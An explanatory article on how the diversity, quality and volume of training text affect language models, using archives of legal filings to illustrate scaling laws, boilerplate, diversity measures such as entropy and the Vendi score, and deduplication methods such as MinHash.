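# Diversity, quality and volume in language model training data, with legal filings as the example

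## What a model learns from text, and why more of the same adds less

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and choosing that text is one of their main decisions. Size alone is a poor guide, because two collections can hold the same number of words while one covers a hundred subjects and the other repeats a few hundred standard documents with the names changed. Legal filings are a good example. Courts have accumulated enormous numbers of complaints, motions, briefs and orders. Much of the writing is careful, but a great deal of it recurs from one case to the next. Someone with such an archive who wants to train a model has to decide how much of it to use.

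### Tokens, loss and compute

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257 possible tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next at each position in the text. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. One reading of the whole dataset is called a pass, or in many papers an epoch.

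The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln p

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 at every position. Researchers average the loss over many tokens of held-out text. They keep this text out of training because a model can lower its loss on familiar text by memorising it.

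Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6NT

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. A model of 8 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²² operations. Nothing in the formula depends on what the token is. The words "respectfully submitted" at the foot of a motion cost as much to train on as the same number of tokens from the central holding of an appeal court.

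### Scaling laws and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data was the limiting factor, loss was proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.095, so each doubling of the data cut loss by about 6%. That reduction takes 10 billion more tokens when starting from 10 billion, but a trillion more when starting from a trillion. Each extra token therefore reduces loss by less, even when none of the text is repeated.

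Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put model size and data into one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on too little text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concludes from more than 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The paper tests this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher used the same compute but had four times the parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a large set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

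The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is now mainly a historical reference point. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for far longer because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked 257 published models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. For models that use only part of their parameters on each token, the median was 1,640 per active parameter.

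Researchers also doubt that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. *Skaling* (2026) estimates that it falls as compute grows. A Chinchilla-type formula extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the newer estimates give 20 to 40 for the same data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, mentions that one group found the best ratio to be lower for higher-quality data.

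An 8-billion-parameter model at the median ratio is trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, and a developer who has to find that much text will welcome any large archive. But a small model on a long run also has ample opportunity to learn the standard phrases of court documents early, after which the training text keeps repeating them. In a scaling law, all these tokens count equally toward T. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, separates raw tokens from effective information because two collections with equal token counts can differ in coverage, duplication and difficulty.

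### Why familiar text teaches little

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. As p approaches 1, both the loss and the adjustment that training makes approach zero. At the model's output, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.95 when the token had a probability of 0.05 and only 0.01 when it had a probability of 0.99.

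In an invented example, a legal filing has 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are boilerplate, meaning standard wording that recurs in many documents with little or no change. Here it consists of the caption, the recital of jurisdiction, the signature block and the certificate of service. A trained model gives each boilerplate token a probability of 0.99. The other 200 tokens carry the facts and the argument, and the model gives each a probability of 0.05. The boilerplate contributes 800 × 0.01005, or about 8.0, to the total loss, and the rest contributes 200 × 2.996, or about 599.1. Boilerplate therefore uses 80% of the compute but contributes about 1.3% of the loss. Its share is about 4% if we instead measure how strongly training pushes up the score of each correct token, which is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

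The result depends heavily on how well the model already predicts the standard wording. The shares below assume that the other 200 tokens stay at 0.05.

| Probability given to each boilerplate token | Loss per boilerplate token | Boilerplate's share of the filing's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Some boilerplate is useful training data. A model has to see some certificates of service to learn what one looks like, and that knowledge is useful for drafting filings. But an archive with ten million certificates has far more than the model needs to learn this.

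In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and followed the loss on single tokens. The loss on a given token typically stayed level, dropped within one short stretch of training, and then stayed level again. The smooth curve of a scaling law was the sum of many such drops at different times. The loss dropped early for common tokens and for tokens that a model can predict from the few words before them, and late for tokens that depend on a long stretch of earlier text. Boilerplate is common and predictable from the few words before it, so the loss on it should drop early, and later copies should barely lower it further.

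High loss, though, does not always mean that there is something to learn. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) further trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, then sorted some 320,000 validation tokens by how their loss changed. Loss started low and stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell notably for 26%, and rose for 12%. It stayed high for the remaining 11%, probably because those tokens are inherently unpredictable. Filings are full of such tokens: docket numbers, dates, street addresses, sums of money. A model cannot learn to predict the docket number of a case that was not in its training data, however much it trains on other filings. Part of the 599 in the example above therefore cannot be learned, and selecting filings by highest loss alone would favor schedules of figures and badly scanned pages. To avoid this problem, Lin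 and colleagues trained a separate reference model on good text and subtracted its loss from that of the model in training. The difference, called excess loss, is high for tokens that a model can learn but this one has not yet learned.

A developer also can't easily skip the uninformative tokens inside a document. The model predicts each token from everything before it, so it must process the caption to reach the argument. Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for reweighting whole samples rather than single tokens. Unless someone removes the standard passages beforehand, developers in practice have to select or weight whole documents.

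### Displaced text and memorised text

When a model is trained on a fixed number of tokens, adding text from one source leaves less room for text from others. The model may still learn something from the millionth motion for an extension of time, but that motion is worth including only if the model would learn more from it than from the page of chemistry or computer code it displaces.

Wang and colleagues measured one version of this trade-off by changing only how often a model saw text that was already in its training pool. They trained a model of 290 million parameters and recorded when it learned each token in a pool of a billion. They then ranked the samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest. Loss on validation text fell 11% faster than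 under the original selection. A second version, which updated the selection throughout a run of 5 billion tokens, gave a speed-up of about 12%. These are modest gains on a small model.

Displacement does less harm when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, because a developer can then train on all the text and repeat it. Each further pass also adds less, but the decline is slow at first. In fits by Huang and colleagues for a model of 134 million parameters, four passes over deduplicated text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over fresh text.

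Repetition can also lead a model to memorise text. A model can lower its loss on a passage by learning a general pattern that the passage follows, or by storing the passage itself. The more often the same words recur, the more storing them lowers the loss, but storage takes up parameters that could have held something more widely useful. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, proposed this to explain the worse performance they saw when a small part of the training data recurred many times. They suspect there is a middle range of repetition where a model can memorise the repeated text but uses much of its capacity to do so. A model can't memorise a large set from a few repeats, and a tiny set takes up little capacity however often it recurs.

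Their main evidence for this idea is that copying, which means continuing a passage that appeared earlier in the same document, got worse out of proportion to the overall loss. So did induction heads, the internal components that researchers believe carry out copying. Copying works the same way whatever the text is about, so its decline fits a shift from general patterns to stored passages. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but a later result suggests that the cause is not specific to language models. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that damage peaked at moderate repetition both in language models and in a simple linear regression with duplicated rows. In the language models, the worst case wasted about a third of the training compute. Both groups repeated exact copies, whereas a thousand eviction complaints on one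 form would each have their own tenant and arrears, so the damage figures may not apply to them directly.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call an archive "repetitive" or "low quality" may have any of several things in mind.

- Exact repetition: a firm files the same brief in forty related cases, or attaches one exhibit to six motions.
- Shared templates: debt-collection complaints that differ only in the names, the dates and the amount owed. Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates survive even in collections that have been through aggressive deduplication.
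- Narrow subject matter: ten thousand opinions on the meaning of patent claims, each reasoned afresh.
- Poor writing: a rambling complaint, or a clear one that scanning software has garbled.

A document can be well written without adding diversity to the training data, or the reverse. A careful court opinion may be well written but narrow. A standard lease is a template that a competent lawyer probably drafted. A letter to the judge from someone without a lawyer may be hard to follow but unlike anything else in the archive.

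Variety doesn't guarantee value either, since a random string is varied but useless. As a test, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random into documents. Almost any count of distinct phrases would rate these documents as highly diverse, but a model could learn nothing from them beyond the list of words. They also shuffled the words within real web pages. The shuffled pages make no sense as writing, but words like "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document, and their larger models gained something from training on them.

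Duplication, low quality and narrowness call for different treatment. Removing copies does not make an archive less narrow. A quality filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which documents to keep, will keep forty clean copies of a good brief if it scores only the prose. Narrowness may need no treatment beyond a sensible limit on the archive's share of the training tokens.

### What the evidence has to decide

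Most arguments about large, uniform archives conflate three claims. The mildest is that each additional document teaches a model less when it resembles those the model has already seen. The loss formula and the scaling laws strongly support this claim, but how fast the value falls is an open question. The direct way to test this for an archive of filings is to train models on increasing amounts of it and measure their loss on held-out filings and on unrelated text.

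A stronger claim is that training on similar text can make a model worse. If extra filings displace other sources within a fixed token budget, however, the model may get worse at chemistry simply because it was trained on less chemistry. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter has to keep the total amount of repeated text constant and change only how many times each document appears. Chudnovsky and colleagues did this with repeated text fixed at 10% of training tokens.

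The last claim is that better selection beats more text at a given budget. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only when the data is of high quality. Lin and colleagues offer more direct support. Their model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on the loss from only 60% of the tokens, averaged 38.1% on a set of mathematics tests, against 21.6% for the same model trained on all of them. Some of that gain probably came from choosing tokens that suited the tests, because the reference model used to choose them had been trained on half a billion tokens of selected and synthetic mathematics. The budget also matters. Mohri and colleagues found that with enough compute their larger models did best on unfiltered text, so a claim that is true for one developer may be false for another with the same archive and a hundred times the compute.

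## Measuring how varied an archive of legal filings is

The more filings repeat one another, the faster extra ones lose their value. A filing can be a company's annual report, a one-page motion or a two-hundred-page merger agreement, so a single figure for an archive's diversity means little until its owner knows what kinds of document the archive holds.

### What a large legal archive contains

In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) describe an open collection of 132 million documents from 16 mostly governmental and legal sources. They chose sources whose legal status or licence lets developers train on them, and have used the collection for their own small models. They estimate that it contains 1.35 trillion tokens. About 975 billion of these, or 72%, come from EDGAR, the public database of documents that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange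 Commission. Patents supply 82 billion, the US federal court documents archived in RECAP supply 65 billion (5%), and the Official Journal of the European Union supplies 52 billion. They extrapolated these totals from a sample of 57.8 million documents. The totals exclude poor scans and some data formats, and including them could double or triple the count.

A collection built by lawyers consists mostly of corporate disclosure. The central document in EDGAR is the 10-K, the annual report every listed US company has to file. According to *EDGAR-CORPUS* (2021), the 10-K describes all of the company's economic activity for the year. A company therefore writes about the same business under the same headings every year. EDGAR also holds contracts that companies attach to their filings, and lawyers usually draft these from an earlier contract of the same type.

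Court filings are more mixed. A brief may argue a novel point at length, while a notice of appearance is little more than a form. Judges write a new opinion for each case but quote the same legal tests and precedents. Statutes follow strict drafting formulas, though each provision needs to appear only once. They hardly affect the total, since the whole United States Code comes to 70 million tokens, about one for every 14,000 tokens of securities filings.

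The older *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) has a different balance. It contains about 256 GB of English-language text from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings, contracts, regulations, legislative records and casebooks. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 64 billion tokens, close to the size of the RECAP part of KL3M alone. Henderson and colleagues consider the collection diverse enough to test whether skills such as reasoning by analogy carry over between areas of law. This claim is about variety within law and doesn't establish how the collection compares with general web text.

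Bommarito and colleagues present the range of subjects in the KL3M collection as one of its most valuable features. Their examples include food-safety advice on cooking a turducken, protocols for testing vitamins, and geological surveys. They argue that such documents teach specialised vocabulary and step-by-step procedures, and that experts have often reviewed them. But they also call the collection "significantly less diverse" than the Pile and RedPajama, two general-purpose training sets.

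Both statements can be true, because the examples are government publications but most of the tokens come from other documents. Federal websites, the GovInfo publishing service and the federal depository library together supply about 117 billion tokens, under 9% of the total. Training a model on KL3M in its natural proportions would use more than eight tokens of securities filings for each token from those three sources.

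### Copying in annual reports

Investors and regulators have long complained that annual reports are padded, so accounting researchers have measured the padding. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report had 37,370 words.

| What the researchers counted | Median number of words | Median share of the report |
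|---|---|---|
| Words in sentences that recur word for word in the same report | 2,276 | 6% |
| Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 10,882 | 29% |
| Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report | 22,500 | 67% |

The three categories overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. The last two shares probably overstate copying, since a single matching phrase is enough for the whole sentence to be counted, even if the sentence also contains a new figure. Dyer and colleagues say the 6% almost certainly understates redundancy because they required verbatim repetition.

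Taken at face value, the 67% means that ten consecutive reports from one company contain about as much new text as four unrelated reports, because the first is entirely new and each of the other nine is only a third new. Median length roughly doubled over the period, while the number of words in boilerplate sentences and in carried-over sentences about tripled. Nearly all the added length came from three of the 150 topics the researchers identified: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. Much of the increase came from new disclosure rules, and companies to which a rule was less relevant often complied with especially generic text. An archive weighted toward recent years will therefore have more tokens per report, and a larger share of them will be boilerplate.

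These percentages do not apply to court filings, because no rule makes a litigant describe the same dispute again every year. Templates in filings spread mainly between cases and within law firms. Boilerplate also appears in government records elsewhere. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) describes an experiment that sorted official decisions into between 5 and 100 clusters by similarity and checked the document at the center of each. The vast majority of these central documents contained boilerplate, and the proportion rose with the number of clusters. But templates are especially likely to be at the center of a cluster, so the result is weak evidence of what share of all the text is boilerplate.

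### Duplicates, compression and distinct phrases

The simplest measure of repetition is the duplicate share, which is the fraction of documents or tokens that repeat something already in the collection. It depends on the unit of text being compared. The 10-K figures range from 6% to 67% because the researchers varied both the length of the match and the text they compared it with. A search for identical whole reports would have found almost none, since each report has at least a new date and new accounts. A figure such as "2% duplicates" is therefore almost meaningless unless the archive's owner also states what counts as a duplicate.

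Loose matching causes the opposite error, treating different documents as near-duplicates. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) notes that templated subsections make US bills look alike even when their policies are unrelated. The researchers had annotators label these passages in order to exclude them. Two court complaints with the same caption and jurisdictional recital could likewise look like near-duplicates even though they describe different events.

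Compression avoids having to choose a unit. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) defines the compression ratio as

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

so that a higher ratio means more redundancy. Other researchers turn the fraction upside down under the same name. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), the compression ratio is compressed size over original size, and a value near 1 indicates high diversity. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which way round they are.

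*CurLL* (2025) reports that English Wikipedia compresses to 37.79% of its original size, which is a useful reference value. The paper's own dataset, written for children of ten and under, compresses to between 30.77% and 35.60%. The paper presents the closeness of these numbers as evidence of rich and varied language. It may also mean that compression is barely affected by the difference in subject matter between an encyclopedia and a set of children's texts. Meaningless text can also have a much higher ratio than Wikipedia, since lower-case letters drawn at random compress to about 59% at best.

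Standard gzip also misses most repetition between long documents, because it finds repeats only within the preceding 32 kilobytes. The median 10-K is roughly 220 kilobytes, so when gzip reaches a paragraph that the company copied from last year's report, the original is usually too far back. As a result, gzip compresses two identical annual reports, placed end to end, little better than two different ones. A compressor with a longer window solves this if each company's reports are close together in the file.

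A third approach is to count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. For example, "the motion is denied the motion is granted" contains seven two-word sequences, five of them different, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. The repeated phrases lower the score even though the two rulings are opposites. Two paraphrases of one ruling with no words in common would score the maximum of 1. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that counts like this capture only surface variation.

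The score also falls as a collection grows, because the number of distinct phrases grows more slowly than the amount of text. A sample of 10 million words from an archive will look more diverse than the whole archive, so comparisons are fair only between samples of equal size.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary. If pᵢ is the share of the text's tokens that are token i, then

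H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. A text that used 256 different tokens equally often would have an entropy of 8 bits, and one that used a single token would have an entropy of 0. Bommarito and colleagues calculated the entropy of individual documents in KL3M and reported the median for each source.

| Kind of document | Tokens in KL3M | Median length in tokens | Median entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
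| Contracts attached to SEC filings | counted within EDGAR | not reported | 7.95 |
| Court opinions | 16.7 billion | 1,426 | 7.63 |
| Securities filings (EDGAR) | 975 billion | not reported | 7.45 |
| Court documents (RECAP) | 65 billion | 977 | 7.07 |
| United States Code | 0.07 billion | 360 | 6.57 |
| Federal regulations | 0.14 billion | 206 | 6.29 |
| Dockets (lists of the steps in a case) | 7.4 billion | 2,344 | 6.24 |

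The table gives the median entropy of individual documents, so it does not rank sources by diversity. Contracts are near the top even though lawyers copy them from one another, because a thousand copies of a varied contract have the same median entropy as one. Pooling all the documents before counting tokens does not solve this, because copying everything a thousand times leaves every token's share unchanged.

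Length also distorts the figures. A document of 206 tokens, the median for federal regulations, cannot have an entropy above log₂ 206, or 7.7 bits, even if it never repeats a token. Some of the low scores for statutes and regulations therefore result from short sections. Short length does not explain the low entropy of dockets, which are longer than most opinions. Their entropy also varies very little between documents, which is consistent with clerks entering the same few kinds of event again and again.

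The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also affects the score. The one used for KL3M suits legal and financial English, and Bommarito and colleagues warn that other subjects and languages tend to score higher partly for that reason. A second, smaller set of RECAP documents in the same collection has a median of 7.80 bits, against 7.07 for the main set. This gap within one archive is wider than the gap between securities filings and court opinions.

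Entropy is more informative about KL3M when applied to its sources. If pᵢ is each source's share of the tokens and the logarithms are natural, the entropy is about 1.15. Raising e to that power gives about 3.2, so although KL3M has 16 sources, it is about as concentrated as a collection drawn equally from three.

### The Vendi score

The step from an entropy to an effective number of sources treats any two sources as completely different. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced *The Vendi Score* (2022), extended the idea to items that may be partly alike. For n documents, the calculation starts from a table K of similarities between every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. It divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which are n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

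Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If the documents fall into groups of identical copies with nothing in common between groups, each group has one eigenvalue equal to its share of the documents, and the remaining eigenvalues are zero. The first three rows below follow from that rule. In the last row, four complaints written from one template have a similarity of 0.9 to one another.

| Four documents | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
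|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| One template | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 1.42 |

For two identical pairs, for example, the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, and its exponential is 2. The score works as a count of effectively different documents. It also handles templates sensibly, whereas an exact duplicate share would count four complaints written from templates as unique.

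The similarities usually come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. An embedding model trained on general text may give any two court documents a similarity of 0.5 merely because both are legal. Four unrelated filings would then score 2.9 instead of 4. With the usual cosine similarity, the score also cannot exceed the length of the lists, so with lists of 384 numbers it is at most 384, however many documents the archive holds. A table of similarities for a million documents has a trillion entries, so in practice people score samples.

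Another problem is that common documents outweigh rare ones in the score. Suppose a sample of 1,000 filings has 990 copies of one form and ten filings unlike it and unlike each other. The score is 1.08. Removing all but one of the copies would raise it to 11. So a low score can mean either that an archive lacks variety or that duplicates are hiding its variety.

### The Task2Vec diversity coefficient

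Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, measured diversity by its effect on a language model. They drew random batches of text from a dataset and, for each batch, fine-tuned the last layer of GPT-2, a small older model. They then calculated how sensitive the model's predictions on that batch were to each of its parameters. The resulting list of sensitivities, called a Task2Vec embedding, represents the batch. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two batches:

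diversity = average of d(f₁, f₂) over random pairs of batches

where f₁ and f₂ are the embeddings and d is the distance. US patents scored 0.158, abstracts of biomedical papers 0.168, and the Pile 0.246. To give the scale some reference points, Miranda and colleagues also scored a dataset made almost entirely of one repeated token, at 0.053, and one of tokens drawn at random, at 0.404. Random text therefore has the highest score in the study.

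The coefficient depends on how batches are drawn. For a combination of five datasets, it was 0.217 when each batch mixed text from all five and 0.294 when each batch came from a single dataset. An archive's owner could get a similar rise by drawing each batch from a single court instead of shuffling the documents first.

An average distance can also hide the structure of a collection. In a collection with 50 copies each of two unrelated forms, the average distance between two filings is about 0.5. It is also about 0.5 in a collection of 100 filings where every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi score is 2 for the first collection and about 19 for the second.

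Su and colleagues tested this weakness on a larger scale. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. They checked how well each of 21 measures ordered the sets. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for graph entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the sentences, and 0.77 for the Vendi score, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and they advise against using it. They applied it to ordinary sentence embeddings, so the result casts doubt on the averaging step in the diversity coefficient but doesn't directly test Task2Vec.

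How well even the better measures worked depended on the embedding model. A model trained to detect writing style could not pick up differences in topic, and mean pairwise distance detected uneven topics poorly with one model and well with another. The tests used single sentences, so the measures may behave differently on a forty-page brief.

### Whether a higher score means better training data

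A measure that orders collections correctly may still not help in choosing training data. To test whether the diversity coefficient does, Miranda and colleagues trained 44 models from scratch, with between 51 million and 7 billion parameters. The training data were patents (coefficient 0.158), biomedical abstracts (0.168) or an equal mix of the two (0.195), and the number of training tokens was the same within each comparison. Loss on held-out web text fell as the coefficient rose in all 15 of the runs they plotted. For the GPT-2 models, the coefficient accounted for about 80% of the variation in loss (an R² of 0.79 on one web dataset and 0.82 on another).

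That is decent evidence that a mix of two narrow subjects prepares a model for general text better than either subject alone. It is much weaker evidence for the coefficient itself. Each comparison had only three datasets, and a straight line fitted to three random points has an R² of 0.5 on average. The highest-scoring dataset was also the only one with two subjects, so any measure that scores a mixture above its parts would have predicted that it would do best. Several models also had very little training. The one with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 180 million tokens, and the one with 7 billion on about 6 million. The choice of test also matters to the owner of a legal archive, because Miranda and colleagues deliberately tested on varied web text, and a model intended only for drafting motions might show no such benefit.

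Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, included a control that the other study lacked, a random sample of the same size. They started with 2.4 billion words of French from Wikipedia and other open sources. Every reduced dataset contained the same random 5% of this text, plus either more random sentences or sentences that a search program picked to raise the entropy of the word counts. The models were 200-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Developers use it mainly to classify and label text, so the results may not hold for models that generate text.

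After the usual fine-tuning on six tasks, the models pretrained on reduced datasets did about as well as the one pretrained on everything, even with as little as 6% of the text and 27% of the training time. This held for both random and diverse samples. Differences appeared on two labelling tasks when the researchers froze the pretrained model and trained only a small added component.

| Words of training text | MEDIA, random | MEDIA, diverse | MultiATIS++, random | MultiATIS++, diverse |
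|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 million | 51.9 | 61.5 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| 230–240 million | 59.7 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| About 400 million | 60.3 | 59.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The model trained on all 2.4 billion words scored 58.9 on MEDIA and 83.2 on MultiATIS++. Selecting text for entropy helped most when the sample was smallest, and the advantage was gone by 400 million words. This may be because a larger random sample already includes most of the rare words that the program selects for. The diverse datasets also had higher loss during training, so a developer who judged them by training loss alone would have rejected them.

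Estève and colleagues found that cutting the data by 94% worked almost as well with random selection as with selection for diversity. Without the random samples, they could have credited the result to diversity. The same control can be run on an archive of filings with little compute, by training one small model on the selected documents and another on a random draw with the same number of tokens. A random draw from a template-heavy archive will also be full of templates, though, so selecting for diversity may help more there than it did on French Wikipedia.

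## Finding and removing repeated text

Developers usually remove extra copies before they select or weight documents. Deduplication software compares documents or passages, groups the ones that match, and keeps one or a few from each group. What gets removed depends on what counts as a match, and a loose test can delete a case whose facts appear nowhere else in the archive.

### Cleaning rules and exact hashing

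Some repeated text has recognisable wording or a predictable position, so a simple rule can delete it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) wrote search patterns for individual sources in *The Common Pile v0.1*, an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed text that includes court opinions, to delete page numbers, document preambles and licence statements. An owner of US federal filings could write similar patterns for the caption, the signature block, the certificate of service and the line that the courts' electronic filing system stamps on every page.

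The page stamp is safe to delete. It interrupts sentences at page breaks and makes two copies of one brief look different to software. A caption is more useful because it names the court and the parties, and a model trained without captions would struggle to draft one, so the owner might keep them in a sample of filings. Deletion rules can also remove text worth keeping. A rule that deletes everything after "Respectfully submitted" would also delete any exhibits behind the brief, so someone should read a few hundred of its deletions before running it on the whole archive.

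Exact hashing then finds identical documents. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never do, so the software only has to look for matching numbers. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for later training stages, applies the standard SHA-256 hash to normalised text, which usually means text with consistent capitals and spacing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing identical pages within each of 104 Common Crawl snapshots and then across all of them. The second pass removed 43% of the remaining documents and left 12.7 billion.

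But changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so exact hashing leaves filings on a shared template untouched.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

The usual measure of overlap between two documents is their Jaccard similarity. It is the number of distinct n-grams that both contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. Ten million filings form about 50 trillion pairs, so calculating it for every pair is impractical. MinHash estimates the similarity from a short signature for each document:

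1. Split each document into overlapping sequences, typically of five words.
2. Apply a hash function to every sequence and keep only the smallest result.
3. Repeat with many different hash functions. The list of smallest results is the signature.
4. Divide the signature into bands, and treat two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one band.

A hash function in effect puts all the sequences in a random order. Two documents have the same smallest result when the sequence that comes first in this order, out of all those in either document, is one they share. The chance of that equals their Jaccard similarity s. With r numbers per band, a given band matches with probability s^r. With b bands, the chance that at least one matches is

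P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, each band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so the chance that at least one band matches is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 450 bands of 20, which takes far more computation but separates similar from dissimilar documents more sharply.

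| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

The 5% in the first row matters for an archive with many loosely similar filings, because the setting that needs less computation would match about 53,000 of every million pairs that share half their phrases. Many developers therefore check the candidate pairs. The Olmo 3 team calculated the true Jaccard similarity, and Lee and colleagues also required an edit similarity above 0.8, which means that turning one document into the other changes fewer than a fifth of the tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, but its developers skipped it in some cases for very long documents and highly repetitive groups, both of which are common in a legal archive.

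After matching, the software groups the documents. If A matches C and B matches C, all three end up in one group even when A and B do not match. If a law firm changed its form complaint a little every year, a 1998 filing and a 2025 filing could end up in the same group despite having little in common, and only one filing from the whole group would be kept. Penedo and colleagues kept a random member of each group, and the Olmo 3 team kept the most recent.

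*HUKUKBERT* (2026), a project to build a language model for Turkish law, removed nearly 2 million decisions of Turkey's Supreme Court of Appeals using a similarity threshold of 0.90. A threshold this high keeps most decisions that have their own reasoning. But a short decision that upholds a judgment may consist almost entirely of standard wording, and removing it also removes an example of how the court ruled.

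MinHash also misses a short document inside a long one. If a 5,000-word brief reappears as an exhibit in a 50,000-word appendix, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.1, and MinHash will almost never match them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, of which MinHash removed only 0.225%. Yet of 2,944 documents that the researchers then sampled as possible held-out text, 180 were at least half contained in the training text.

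### Repeated passages, Bloom filters and embeddings

Lee and colleagues found repeated passages inside otherwise different documents by joining all the documents into one long sequence and building a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For "banana" the sorted order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, so the two places where "ana" occurs are next to each other. Two copies of a paragraph also end up side by side, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more and left the rest of each document in place.

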